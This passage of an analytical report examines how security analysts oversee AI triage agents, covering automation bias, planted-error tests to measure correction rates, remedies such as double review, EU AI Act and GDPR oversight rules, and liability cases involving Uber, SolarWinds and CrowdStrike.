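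This fits what practitioners said about normalisation, but it is weak evidence of the cause. The results section doesn't report acceptance rates or the number of participants, and some participants were not SOC analysts. Everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, so the people who stayed sceptical may have been more sceptical to begin with. A single session also can't show what happens after six months.

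Doctors who review AI-written text miss many errors too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians checked AI-drafted patient messages that contained planted errors. They caught between a quarter and a third of the errors, and were about equally likely to notice incorrect information and missing information. In a SOC, missing information might be a login that the AI's summary leaves out.

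Expertise probably helps people recognise a wrong answer when they check closely, but it may not make them more likely to check. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that experts also over-rely on AI, especially just outside their own field, as when an experienced programmer uses it to write in an unfamiliar language. Several of Thurner's participants argued that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors. Others thought language models were most useful to junior staff, who would be the least able to check them if the first group is right. Thurner and colleagues recommend an experiment that compares junior and senior analysts under time pressure, with and without AI.

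### Four causes that need different remedies

An unchecked verdict can have several causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Planted errors can help a SOC tell the causes apart:

| Cause | Likely pattern in planted tests | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention | The analyst has time and knows this type of attack, but doesn't open the evidence or reads it carelessly | More frequent targets, breaks, or judging before seeing the verdict |
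| Reasonable trust | The analyst skips the safest alerts and still checks the risky ones | Accurate error rates, and automatic closure of the safest alerts |
| Time pressure | The analyst catches errors on quiet days and misses them on busy ones | Fewer alerts per person, or more staff |
| Loss of skill | The analyst misses the attack even with plenty of time and no AI verdict | Training and regular practice without AI |

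Checking less can be a reasonable response to a low error rate, but it is easy to mistake for carelessness. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives the example of a reviewer checking a financial brief. Looking up every figure takes 27 minutes, and a missed error loses ten hours, so a full check is worthwhile only if the chance of an error is above 27/600, or 4.5%. Skipping the full check at a 1% error rate is sensible, provided that rate is accurate. The reviewer in the paper's test was an AI that was told the error rate, whereas a SOC usually has only a vague idea of how many attacks its AI misses.

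One of Thurner's participants argued that over-reliance would not matter if the AI never made errors. The argument can also hold for an AI that merely makes fewer errors. Suppose an AI misses 10% of attacks and analysts catch half of those, so 5% get through. A better AI misses only 4%, but analysts stop looking carefully and catch a tenth of its errors, so 3.6% get through. The organisation is safer even though oversight has got much worse. But if attackers then learn to fool the AI and it misses 10% again, 9% of attacks will get through, nearly twice as many as at the start.

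Loss of skill makes this kind of reversal more dangerous because the analysts can't simply go back to checking properly. Mitchell and colleagues connect it to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice people get for the moments when they must take over. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of deskilling and weaker critical thinking among people who use AI. Much of this evidence is recent and comes from other kinds of work, such as essay writing, so it makes skill loss among security analysts plausible but doesn't show how quickly it happens. One of Thurner's participants predicted that a SOC would raise "a generation that relies on it 100%".

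### Planted cases as a remedy

Planted cases may improve vigilance as well as measure it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to look for a T among Ls, with a T on 10% of screens. They then mixed in extra screens that always contained a T and told students afterwards where it was. Students found more of the ordinary Ts, and false alarms stayed rare.

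In a later experiment with two possible targets, T and O, detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. Eye tracking showed that students did not inspect more items but looked sooner at those resembling the target they had seen most often in the planted screens, which may explain the improvement. When the researchers planted only one of the two letters, students got no better at finding the other. If a SOC plants only phishing emails, its analysts therefore probably won't get better at spotting stolen accounts.

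The number of planted cases needed could also be a problem. In the first experiment, adding 50 planted screens to 250 ordinary ones raised the share with a target from 10% to 25%. A SOC reviewing benign verdicts, where real attacks are extremely rare, would need about one planted attack for every three ordinary alerts to reach 25%. Smaller numbers may also help, but these experiments don't show how much. Evans and colleagues, by contrast, inserted their cases slowly so that the test would not change the behaviour they wanted to measure. A SOC that plants many attacks to keep its analysts alert will measure a higher correction rate than they achieve in ordinary work.

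Airports already do something similar by inserting images of weapons into luggage X-rays, mainly to train staff and monitor their performance. But planted cases are not clearly better than a second reviewer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports in its full title that inserting them "does not improve sensitivity over double screening". *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments that tried several remedies. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, but false alarms rose too.

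### Judging first and reviewing twice

Analysts can also record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Kunar (2022) tested this in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, using software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. People missed fewer cancers when they searched the image before seeing the marks than when the marks were there from the start, and false alarms did not increase.

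Requiring analysts to make a first judgement before they see the AI's advice is well suited to countering inattention and automation bias, but it uses up much of the time the AI was meant to save. It can also make people stick to a wrong first answer. In Berger and colleagues' data, people whose first judgement was wrong usually kept it after seeing correct AI advice. A SOC might therefore require a first judgement only for a random sample of alerts and for alerts on machines where a missed attack would do serious damage.

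In independent double review, a second person checks each case instead of the first person checking it again. If each reviewer misses a share m of attacks and their mistakes are independent, both miss an attack with probability m². Suppose two analysts both see the agent's benign verdicts and either can escalate an email. At the rates in Microsoft's trial, they would miss 21% of the attacks the agent had mislabelled and wrongly flag 26% of the harmless emails.

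The result is close to what a single analyst achieved without seeing the verdict, but it takes two people. It is also optimistic, because two people who see the same verdict may well make the same mistake. To keep the reviews independent, the second reviewer should see neither the AI's answer nor the first reviewer's. A lack of independence could help explain why findings on double review are mixed. In one experiment where double review failed, the two people searched together.

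The rule for combining judgements also matters. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that pooling several people's judgements usually reduced misses, but not where individuals already missed more than half of the targets. For example, if three independent reviewers each miss 60% of attacks, a majority vote misses 65%. If any one of them can escalate an alert, only 22% of attacks get through, though again with more false alarms.

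### Rotation, practice and separate reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating people between duties, preserving their skills and building in moments that make reviewers stop and think. The evidence for these measures is mostly indirect. Rotation could reduce fatigue, since the mammogram readers in an earlier example found fewer cancers as a session went on. Moving analysts for a while from reviewing benign verdicts to investigating confirmed attacks might also help, because seeing frequent targets made people more alert in the search experiments. A compulsory pause may not be enough on its own, because making people wait before they answered did not eliminate the prevalence effect.

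The obvious remedy for skill loss is regular practice without AI, such as having each analyst investigate a few tickets a week, including some planted attacks. If an analyst catches 80% of attacks alone but only 40% after seeing a false benign verdict, they still have the skill, and the problem is probably attention or trust. If both figures are 40%, hiding the verdict won't help. These sessions also prepare the team to work when the AI isn't available.

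Some reviewers have a reason to approve, as analysts did under the pay rules in Microsoft's trial. In a SOC, someone with a target for closed cases, or a manager who has promised savings from the AI, also benefits from quick reviews. It makes sense to give a sample of cases to people with no such target and let someone other than the tool's sponsor choose the planted errors. This suggestion is based on incentives, and experiments would be needed to measure how much it improves correction rates. One of Thurner's participants already works under a similar rule, requiring at least two people to agree before the team releases a new response procedure.

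### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Many of Thurner's participants wanted the AI to give its reasoning and sources so that they could verify its answers, but others doubted that this would help. One engineer warned that a language model can produce persuasive arguments for wrong answers, and an analyst said that its citations are not always reliable. Explanations could therefore increase trust in both correct and incorrect verdicts.

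Some evidence supports this objection. Participants in Malamas and Koutras's study accepted assertively worded recommendations more often than hedged ones. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took fluent writing or the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. The justifications in Microsoft's trial did not seem to help analysts tell attacks from harmless emails, but the trial did not test verdicts without justifications, so it can't show what effect the justifications had.

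Some explanations are easier to check than others. If the AI writes a paragraph arguing that a login is normal, the analyst has to judge the argument. If it links to the login record, or provides a screenshot of the kind that university analysts came to rely on, the analyst can check a fact in seconds. Checking that fact won't reveal evidence the AI never looked for, so an explanation should also list which logs the AI searched and which searches found nothing.

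Defenders of explanations can also point out that people need a reason to accept correct verdicts. Analysts who distrust every verdict will reverse many good decisions and save no time. An explanation is useful if it helps analysts tell right verdicts from wrong ones. A SOC can test this by giving two groups of analysts the same mix of correct verdicts and planted errors, and showing the explanations to only one group.

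### Estimating a correction rate

A team can test how many of its AI's missed attacks its analysts would catch by spreading, say, 20 simulated attacks of several types over a few weeks of ordinary work. Each comes with a false benign verdict and a plausible justification. One person keeps the list of planted cases, makes sure that nobody isolates a real machine because of one, and counts how many the analysts escalate. The team also needs cases with correct verdicts to measure how often analysts wrongly overturn them.

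If analysts catch 8 of the 20, the measured correction rate is 40%. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives the range of true rates that fit this result:

(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here r is the measured rate, n is the number of planted attacks, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With r = 0.4 and n = 20, the range is roughly 22% to 61%. More planted attacks narrow it:

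| Planted attacks | Caught | 95% interval for the correction rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 22% to 61% |
| 50 | 20 | 28% to 54% |
| 100 | 40 | 31% to 50% |
| 200 | 80 | 33% to 47% |

Twenty cases are enough to show that this team is neither approving everything nor catching nearly everything, but too few to describe individual analysts. If five analysts each received four planted attacks and the team caught eight in total, everyone could have caught some, or two people could have caught all of theirs and the other three none. The interval is also valid only if the planted attacks resemble the ones the AI misses, and the attacks the AI misses may be harder to spot.

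Detecting a decline takes many more cases. If the team caught 12 of 20 planted attacks in January and 8 of 20 in June, the measured rate fell by 20 percentage points, but the margin of error on that change is about 30 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 60% to 40%, the team would need about 95 planted attacks in each period. A small SOC could combine results over a year, though it would then notice a decline much later, or share test cases with other organisations, though these would fit its own network less well.

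## What the law requires of a human overseer: the EU AI Act and data protection

European law doesn't set a correction rate for SOCs to meet. The EU's AI Act describes what overseers of certain AI systems must be able to do, but it probably doesn't cover most security tools. Data protection law can apply to any tool that seriously affects somebody, and how it applies depends on whether a person really took part in the decision.

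### What Articles 14 and 26 ask for

The AI Act reserves its oversight duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 is addressed mainly to the provider, the company that develops the system. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The organisation that uses the system, called the deployer, must receive it in a form that enables its overseers to:

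- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

A validator mainly needs the power to disregard a recommendation, while a supervisor needs the power to reverse an action or stop the system. A "safe state" is harder to define for a security system than for a factory machine, because stopping a containment agent halfway through an attack may leave some infected computers connected.

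The Act defines automation bias as a tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. Its main remedy is to enable people to remain aware of this tendency, which is weak protection. In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts knew that about one in 20 benign verdicts was wrong, yet they missed 46% of the attacks that had been wrongly labelled benign. The Act goes further only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. There are exceptions for policing and border control.

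The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duties of deployers. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. A second analyst could use these logs to redo closed cases, a step missing from the university study.

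These articles cover most of what an overseer needs to correct an AI, but they don't mention time. A SOC could give an analyst good training, a working reject button and 400 verdicts to review in an eight-hour shift, which leaves 72 seconds for each. A regulator could argue that this falls short of "necessary support", but the Act sets no minimum review time. It also doesn't require anyone to show that overseers catch errors.

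### When the duties begin

Neither article applies yet. High-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published by then.

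Systems on the market before the deadline get a grace period that lasts until their design changes significantly. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they use an older system, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. Security products change constantly, and it is unclear whether replacing the language model behind an agent would count as a significant change.

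Article 4 of the AI Act already applies to every SOC that uses AI, whatever the risk class. It originally required organisations to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy, meaning the knowledge to use AI sensibly. Since the Omnibus, organisations only have to take measures to support AI literacy, without guaranteeing any particular level. A short course would probably be enough, and many security professionals have not had even that much formal training in AI.

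### Which security tools count as high-risk

Annex III lists specific uses in eight areas, including critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement, but not cybersecurity. A security tool would most obviously be covered by the entry on "safety components" in digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Recital 55 appears to rule this out. In the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not qualify as safety components. Recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law but do not create rules.

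The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) take the same view. They were open for consultation until June 2026, and the Commission's website still called them a draft in September. The final version will not be binding either. The general part, the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), acknowledges that only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

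Under the draft, adding a human reviewer also does not make a high-risk system low-risk, because classification depends on the system's purpose as the provider intends it. A provider can claim an exemption if the system does only narrow or preparatory work. Human involvement may help to prove that, but requiring human approval is not enough by itself.

A phishing filter is the easiest case to classify, because Annex III doesn't mention email security and the European Commission says that a system that detects suspicious email addresses and identifies stolen data falls outside the infrastructure entry. The Article 14 duties would therefore not apply to an agent that closes thousands of reported emails without review, however many attacks it missed. They could apply if the employer also used the system to rank staff by how often they clicked on bad links, because evaluating workers' behaviour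 is a listed use.

An automatic containment tool in a power company is harder to classify. The infrastructure entry applies only if a member state has formally identified the company as a critical entity and the tool is a safety component. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page places cybersecurity monitoring of an energy grid's networks outside the rules. It describes a system that only alerts security staff and runs independently of the equipment that controls the physical grid.

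A containment tool acts as well as alerts, but that alone probably doesn't make it high-risk. The draft guidelines also exclude a honeypot, a decoy meant to attract intruders, even if it neutralises threats in real time. What a containment tool can disconnect matters more. The exclusion readily applies to a tool that isolates only office laptops. But if the tool can isolate a computer that operators use to balance the grid, a mistake could cause a power cut or damage equipment.

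Under the amended definition, a component is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them, whatever its purpose. A tool that can cut off a grid control computer arguably meets the second test, even though it was built solely for security. Recital 55 supports the opposite reading. So does the draft, which focuses on whether a system directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity, but it predates the amended definition.

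I think the exclusion would probably take precedence for a product sold only as a security tool, particularly if separate safety equipment would prevent physical harm if the tool made a mistake.

A product that also detects equipment faults would have a weaker legal case, because it would not serve cybersecurity alone. Until the Court or the final guidelines address such a tool, a power company can reduce the legal uncertainty by keeping the tool away from control equipment.

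Software that scores employees as insider threats comes closest to a listed use. Annex III covers systems that monitor or evaluate the behaviour of workers, and a European Commission draft gives "employee risk profiling" as an example of evaluating behaviour. But the draft excludes systems that employers use only for safety or medical purposes, or only to safeguard company property. An insider-threat score fits both the example and the exclusion for safeguarding property.

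Suppose the software detects that an engineer has copied 4,000 design files at night and gives her a score of 92 out of 100. If the SOC uses the score only to block further copying, the asset-protection exclusion looks plausible. If the personnel department then uses it in a disciplinary hearing, the employer is evaluating her behaviour for employment purposes. The draft does not cover a score produced for security and later used for discipline. If the software does fall under Annex III, it cannot use the exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, which excludes systems that profile people. The employer would also have to tell workers and their representatives about the software before using it.

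Recital 55 discusses critical infrastructure, so security features built into products are a separate question. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* describes a Commission document, seen by the news outlet Euractiv, under which AI-based cybersecurity components in internet-connected devices would count as high-risk. The Omnibus has since narrowed the idea of a safety function, so it is uncertain whether the Commission would still classify, for example, a wireless router's built-in AI intrusion detector as high-risk.

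### When a score is already a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, already applies and has no exclusion for security tools. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, Article 22 restricts decisions about individuals that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result.

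Having an employee sign off on each decision became a less safe way for an organisation to avoid Article 22 after the EU Court of Justice ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan. A bank refused a loan to someone with a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision because the bank had the final say.

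The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. A poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases", according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The Court reasoned that treating the score as mere preparation would leave a gap in the law, since SCHUFA could say the bank had decided and the bank could say a person had. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the Court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody complains.

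The wording of Article 22 may change. The Commission has proposed separate amendments to data protection law, and AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, objects that they would make automated decisions easier. But *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that a draft from the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, appeared to drop the changes to Article 22.

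### An analyst approves an account suspension

Suppose an AI agent concludes that somebody is misusing an account and recommends suspending it, and an analyst presses "approve". Suspension is a decision about an individual, so the other two conditions matter most:

| Situation | Did a machine decide alone? | Is the effect serious? | Does Article 22 probably apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent locks an employee out for 20 minutes, then an analyst restores access | Yes | Probably not | No |
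| Analyst checks the logs, then suspends a freelancer's account for a month | No | Probably | No |
| Analyst approves the same month-long suspension without opening the logs | Arguably | Probably | Unsettled |
| Agent closes a customer's account for good and nobody reviews it | Yes | Probably | Yes, unless an exception covers it |

SCHUFA matters for the third row. If analysts approve nearly every suspension the agent recommends, they seem to draw strongly on its score. However, SCHUFA involved two separate companies, and the Court worried that the applicant would be unable to get an explanation from either. An employer that runs its own agent is responsible for both the score and the suspension, so that risk is smaller. A court might extend the ruling to this case or only ask whether the analyst's review was real.

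The approval rate would be poor evidence of whether analysts make the decisions, because a perfect reviewer would also approve "almost all cases" if nearly all the agent's recommendations were justified. A better test would be to plant unjustified suspensions among the recommendations. If analysts reject 16 of 20, the organisation has a good argument that they make the decisions, but it will struggle to argue this if they reject only one.

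Security teams may also be able to use the exception for decisions that a law authorises. Recital 71 of the GDPR mentions fraud prevention and the security and reliability of a service as possible grounds, but EU or national law must expressly authorise the decision, so a company's own security policy is not enough.

### The British test of meaningful involvement

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, then rewrote its rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules, in force since February 2026, treat a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

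Guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, makes the test more specific. Reviewers must have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and must weigh it alongside other relevant information. If they routinely agree with the AI and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, the ICO may treat their decisions as solely automated. The guidance also suggests giving reviewers deliberately misleading cases in which they ought to disagree with the AI, the same method as planting errors in a SOC's queue. The ICO has been revising its guidance to fit the 2025 Act, so details may change.

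EU regulators use a similar standard. In guidelines adopted in 2018, they warn that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and say that the overseer should be someone who can change the decision. An analyst who approves suspensions without reading them would probably fail both standards.

The consequences of failing differ more than the tests do. In the EU, the suspension is unlawful unless an exception applies. In the UK, an organisation may generally make significant decisions automatically if it tells people about them and lets them object, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A British company could therefore suspend accounts automatically and have its analysts review appeals. This might catch more mistakes than approving every case in advance, because people who appeal often have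 evidence that the agent lacked. But it wouldn't help people who don't know how to appeal or can't wait for an answer.

### Cyberspace in the US weapons directive

The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapon systems expressly excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities. For the systems it covers, it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

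Because of this exclusion, the directive requires no particular human role when a military AI agent isolates a computer, or even attacks one, so it cannot be cited as a human-oversight rule for cyber defence. Other rules still provide some oversight, including the law of armed conflict and the approvals that American forces need for cyber operations.

### Can oversight rules make matters worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 such policies and found that they depend on oversight that people are bad at providing. The policies allow an agency to use a questionable algorithm if somebody oversees it. If that person can't reliably catch its mistakes, the condition protects nobody but makes the algorithm look acceptable. Green would instead require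 agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to submit both to public review. A specialist in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, makes the related complaint that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea".

This criticism applies more strongly to the GDPR than to the AI Act. Adding a reviewer can take a decision outside Article 22's restriction, so a company has a reason to hire one instead of improving its score. Under the AI Act, a reviewer doesn't change a system's risk class. As Langer and colleagues explain, Article 14 is also meant for risks that remain after the provider has met separate requirements, such as those on accuracy, risk management and record keeping. But neither Article 14 nor those requirements apply to a security tool outside the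 high-risk class, and its vendor can still advertise that a human is in the loop.

The best reply to Green is that imperfect oversight can prevent a good deal of harm. The analysts in Microsoft's trial who saw false benign verdicts still caught 54% of those attacks, all of which would have been missed without a review. Relying on that review as though it caught 95% would be a mistake. A rule that required deployers to measure the correction rate, and to limit what the AI may do when the rate is low, would keep the benefit of review without the false reassurance. Such a rule would be close to what Green proposes.

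Some disagreement would remain about whether to use systems whose overseers fail the test. Green's approach suggests not using them. That may be wrong for a phishing filter, because a SOC that switches it off could leave many emails unchecked and miss more attacks. Green's approach is much easier to defend for insider-threat scores, because an employee can lose their job over a false accusation and the SOC can still investigate suspicious copying without ranking employees.

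## Who answers for a wrong decision: analysts, security chiefs, boards and suppliers

Suppose an intruder steals an employee's password and logs in to a payroll company's file server at two in the morning. An AI agent investigates and calls the login benign because the password was correct and the employee often works late. It never checks which device logged in, though a search would have shown that the company did not own it. An analyst with 360 verdicts to review in an eight-hour shift approves this one after 40 seconds. By morning, the intruder has copied the bank details of 80,000 people.

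Asking who is responsible for a wrong decision mixes up four questions: who made the decision, who could have prevented the error, who must explain it, and who pays.

| | Made the decision? | Could have prevented the error? | Must explain it to | Pays with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Yes, formally | Yes for this alert, but not for all 360 | Their manager | Perhaps their job, seldom damages |
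| Security chief | Chose how analysts review verdicts | Yes, by shortening the queue or planting test cases | The board and investigators | Their job, or a penalty if they mislead someone |
| Board | Approved the tool and the budget | Yes, by paying for more review | Regulators and shareholders | Mostly the company's money |
| Supplier | Built the agent that reached the verdict | Yes, by making it check the device | The customer | Damages, usually up to a limit in the contract |

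At ten minutes each, 360 reviews take 60 hours, or seven and a half eight-hour shifts. The analyst could have caught this error by opening one more record, but could not have reviewed the whole queue carefully without changes that only other people could make.

The analyst is unlikely to owe the victims anything, because in most legal systems an employer is liable for mistakes that staff make in the course of their work. The company and its insurers pay first, as they did at Target. Courts have said much more about security chiefs and suppliers. However, none of the security cases below depended on an AI's assessment, so applying them to the payroll company takes some guesswork.

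### The conviction of Uber's security chief

Joseph Sullivan became Uber's chief security officer in 2015, while the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was investigating the company over an earlier breach. In October 2016 hackers breached Uber again in a very similar way. They took the personal details of 57 million customers and 600,000 drivers, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*.

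According to the appeal judge McKeown (2025) in *USA v. Sullivan*, Uber then paid the hackers $100,000 to delete the data and sign a non-disclosure agreement that presented the theft as research under its bug bounty programme. Sullivan helped draft the agreement and told the chief executive about it, but not Uber's general counsel. He also approved statements to the FTC that Uber's stored data was encrypted, although the breach had exposed unencrypted data.

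A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision of a felony, which means concealing a serious crime. He received three years' probation. The appeal court upheld the conviction, and the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 29 June 2026 (*Order List*, 2026).

The jury convicted Sullivan for the cover-up, and nobody charged him with failing to keep the hackers out. If the payroll company's security chief promptly reports that the agent and the analyst both missed an intruder, nothing in Sullivan's case suggests that the chief has committed a crime. The chief would risk prosecution by later assuring an investigator that analysts examine the evidence behind every verdict, while knowing that they have 80 seconds for each.

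Sullivan argued on appeal that he had no personal duty to disclose to the FTC. The court did not decide whether silence alone could be obstruction without such a duty. Uber did have a duty to disclose, and the court was sure the jury had also found that Sullivan deliberately caused Uber to break it. So security chiefs can commit a crime by deliberately causing their company to withhold a report, even if only the company has to make it. Telling the chief executive did not protect Sullivan, and prosecutors never charged the chief executive.

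### The case against SolarWinds and Tim Brown

The SolarWinds case came closer to making a security chief answer for weak security itself. SolarWinds, which sells software for managing networks, disclosed in 2020 that intruders had compromised its main product, Orion. Three years later the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, charged the company and its security chief, Tim Brown, with fraud and internal control failures.

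The SEC (2023) accused SolarWinds and Brown of overstating the company's security to investors while describing its risks only in generic terms. The SEC relied heavily on internal documents, including a 2018 presentation in which an engineer called the remote access set-up "not very secure" and a warning from Brown to colleagues that critical assets were in "a very vulnerable state". It alleged that Brown knew of such problems but failed to fix them or, at times, to raise them forcefully enough. It sought fines and a ban on Brown serving as an officer or director of a public company.

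A judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024, including the claims about sub-certifications, the internal sign-offs that Brown gave to the managers who certified the company's filings. The judge called those claims "logically unsustainable", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *The SEC’s Risk Disclosure and Controls Claims Against SolarWinds*. The judge also assessed the company's warnings to investors by what the company knew at the time. The surviving fraud claim concerned a statement on SolarWinds' website that, in the SEC's view, overstated the quality of its password and access controls.

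No court decided that claim. The SEC announced on 20 November 2025 that it was dropping the case permanently (*SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown*, 2025). It said the decision was discretionary and did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. Neither side admitted wrongdoing or recovered its costs, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn.

The 2024 ruling is somewhat reassuring for people who sign internal security reports, though it is one trial judge's decision at an early stage. The claim about SolarWinds's website statement is more relevant to the risks of AI oversight. Many companies now tell customers that a human reviews every AI decision. If a company's own tests with planted errors show that its reviewers catch one in ten, that assurance closely resembles the SolarWinds statement, because the company knows something that would change how customers interpret it.

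The SEC charged no SolarWinds executive other than Brown, but its complaint also suggests that he could have solved little of the problem alone. It quotes a warning in an internal document from September 2020 that the volume of security issues had "outstripped the capacity of Engineering teams to resolve". A security chief can report a backlog like that, but somebody else usually decides whether to hire more engineers.

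### What EU law asks of boards

Two EU laws make senior management responsible for such choices. NIS2, a 2022 directive, covers organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure. Article 20 requires their management bodies to approve cybersecurity measures, oversee how staff carry them out, and take training. National law must allow these bodies to be held liable if the organisation breaks its duty to manage cybersecurity risk.

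The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, and takes precedence over NIS2 for them. Article 5 gives the management body "ultimate responsibility" for the firm's technology risk. Its members must assign clear roles, set the budget, approve the policy on technology suppliers and keep their own knowledge up to date. A bank that buys an AI triage service from a supplier remains fully responsible for meeting DORA's requirements.

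One missed intrusion would not by itself break either law, because both require suitable precautions, not perfect results. A hospital board that approved an AI triage agent could defend its decision well, even after a breach, if it had first seen how many planted attacks its analysts catch and then paid for enough staff to review the riskiest verdicts. A board that saw only the vendor's estimate of hours saved would find it much harder to show that it had exercised oversight. Neither article mentions correction rates, so a board has to know to ask for them.

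National law determines what "liable" means under NIS2. German law, for example, makes managers liable to their own organisation, so this rule would not let patients claim compensation from a hospital's directors.

American directors face a lower standard. SolarWinds shareholders sued the company's directors in Delaware, where many American companies are registered, for failing to oversee cybersecurity. The court dismissed the case in 2022 because the shareholders had to show bad faith, not just poor oversight, and had not done so.

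### Delta's suit against CrowdStrike

The payroll company might also try to recover its losses from the agent's supplier. The best-known current test of a security supplier's liability is Delta Air Lines' lawsuit against CrowdStrike. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent customers a defective update to its Falcon software, which crashed more than 8 million Windows computers. The cause was an ordinary programming error and involved no AI verdict. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at more than $500 million, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*.

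Contracts are the main obstacle for a customer in Delta's position. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and the head of a security company, told Security Management that most security vendors' contracts exclude or cap damages of this kind. A customer could therefore win in court and still recover very little.

That helps explain why Delta alleges gross negligence. Courts often refuse to enforce such limits when the supplier was grossly negligent, which in Georgia, where Delta sued, means failing to take even slight care. Delta argues that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. In May 2025 a judge ruled that Delta could try to prove gross negligence, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025).

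CrowdStrike acknowledges that the update was flawed. But it maintains that its subscription agreement authorised it to access and update Delta's systems, the aviation news service ch-aviation reports. It also blames Delta's slow recovery on the airline's outdated technology and refusal to accept help.

Accounts differ on how much of Delta's case survived the ruling. ch-aviation reports that the whole case, apart from two claims Delta had withdrawn, could proceed towards the exchange of evidence and a trial. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* reports that the judge threw out several serious claims, including fraud, and that the contract may still cap any damages. Both report that the gross negligence claim survived. The judge found Delta's allegations sufficient to continue but has not decided whether CrowdStrike was grossly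 negligent.

A cap also gives a supplier less reason to spend money on preventing mistakes. Suppose 100 customers would each lose $500 million in an outage, each contract caps damages at $5 million, and extra testing would reduce the chance of an outage by one in 1,000. The testing is worth $50 million to the customers together, but saves the supplier only $500,000 in expected damages. Fear of losing customers would push the supplier to spend more than that, though probably not 100 times as much.

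The payroll company would have a harder case than Delta. Every triage agent misses some attacks, so one wrong verdict is not evidence that the supplier failed to take even slight care. The company would need stronger evidence, such as proof that the supplier knew its agent often skipped the device check and sold it anyway. The supplier could also point out in court that the customer's own analyst had approved the verdict, which could help its defence even though the 40-second review may have done nothing to protect the 80,000 people.

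### California's claim against OpenAI

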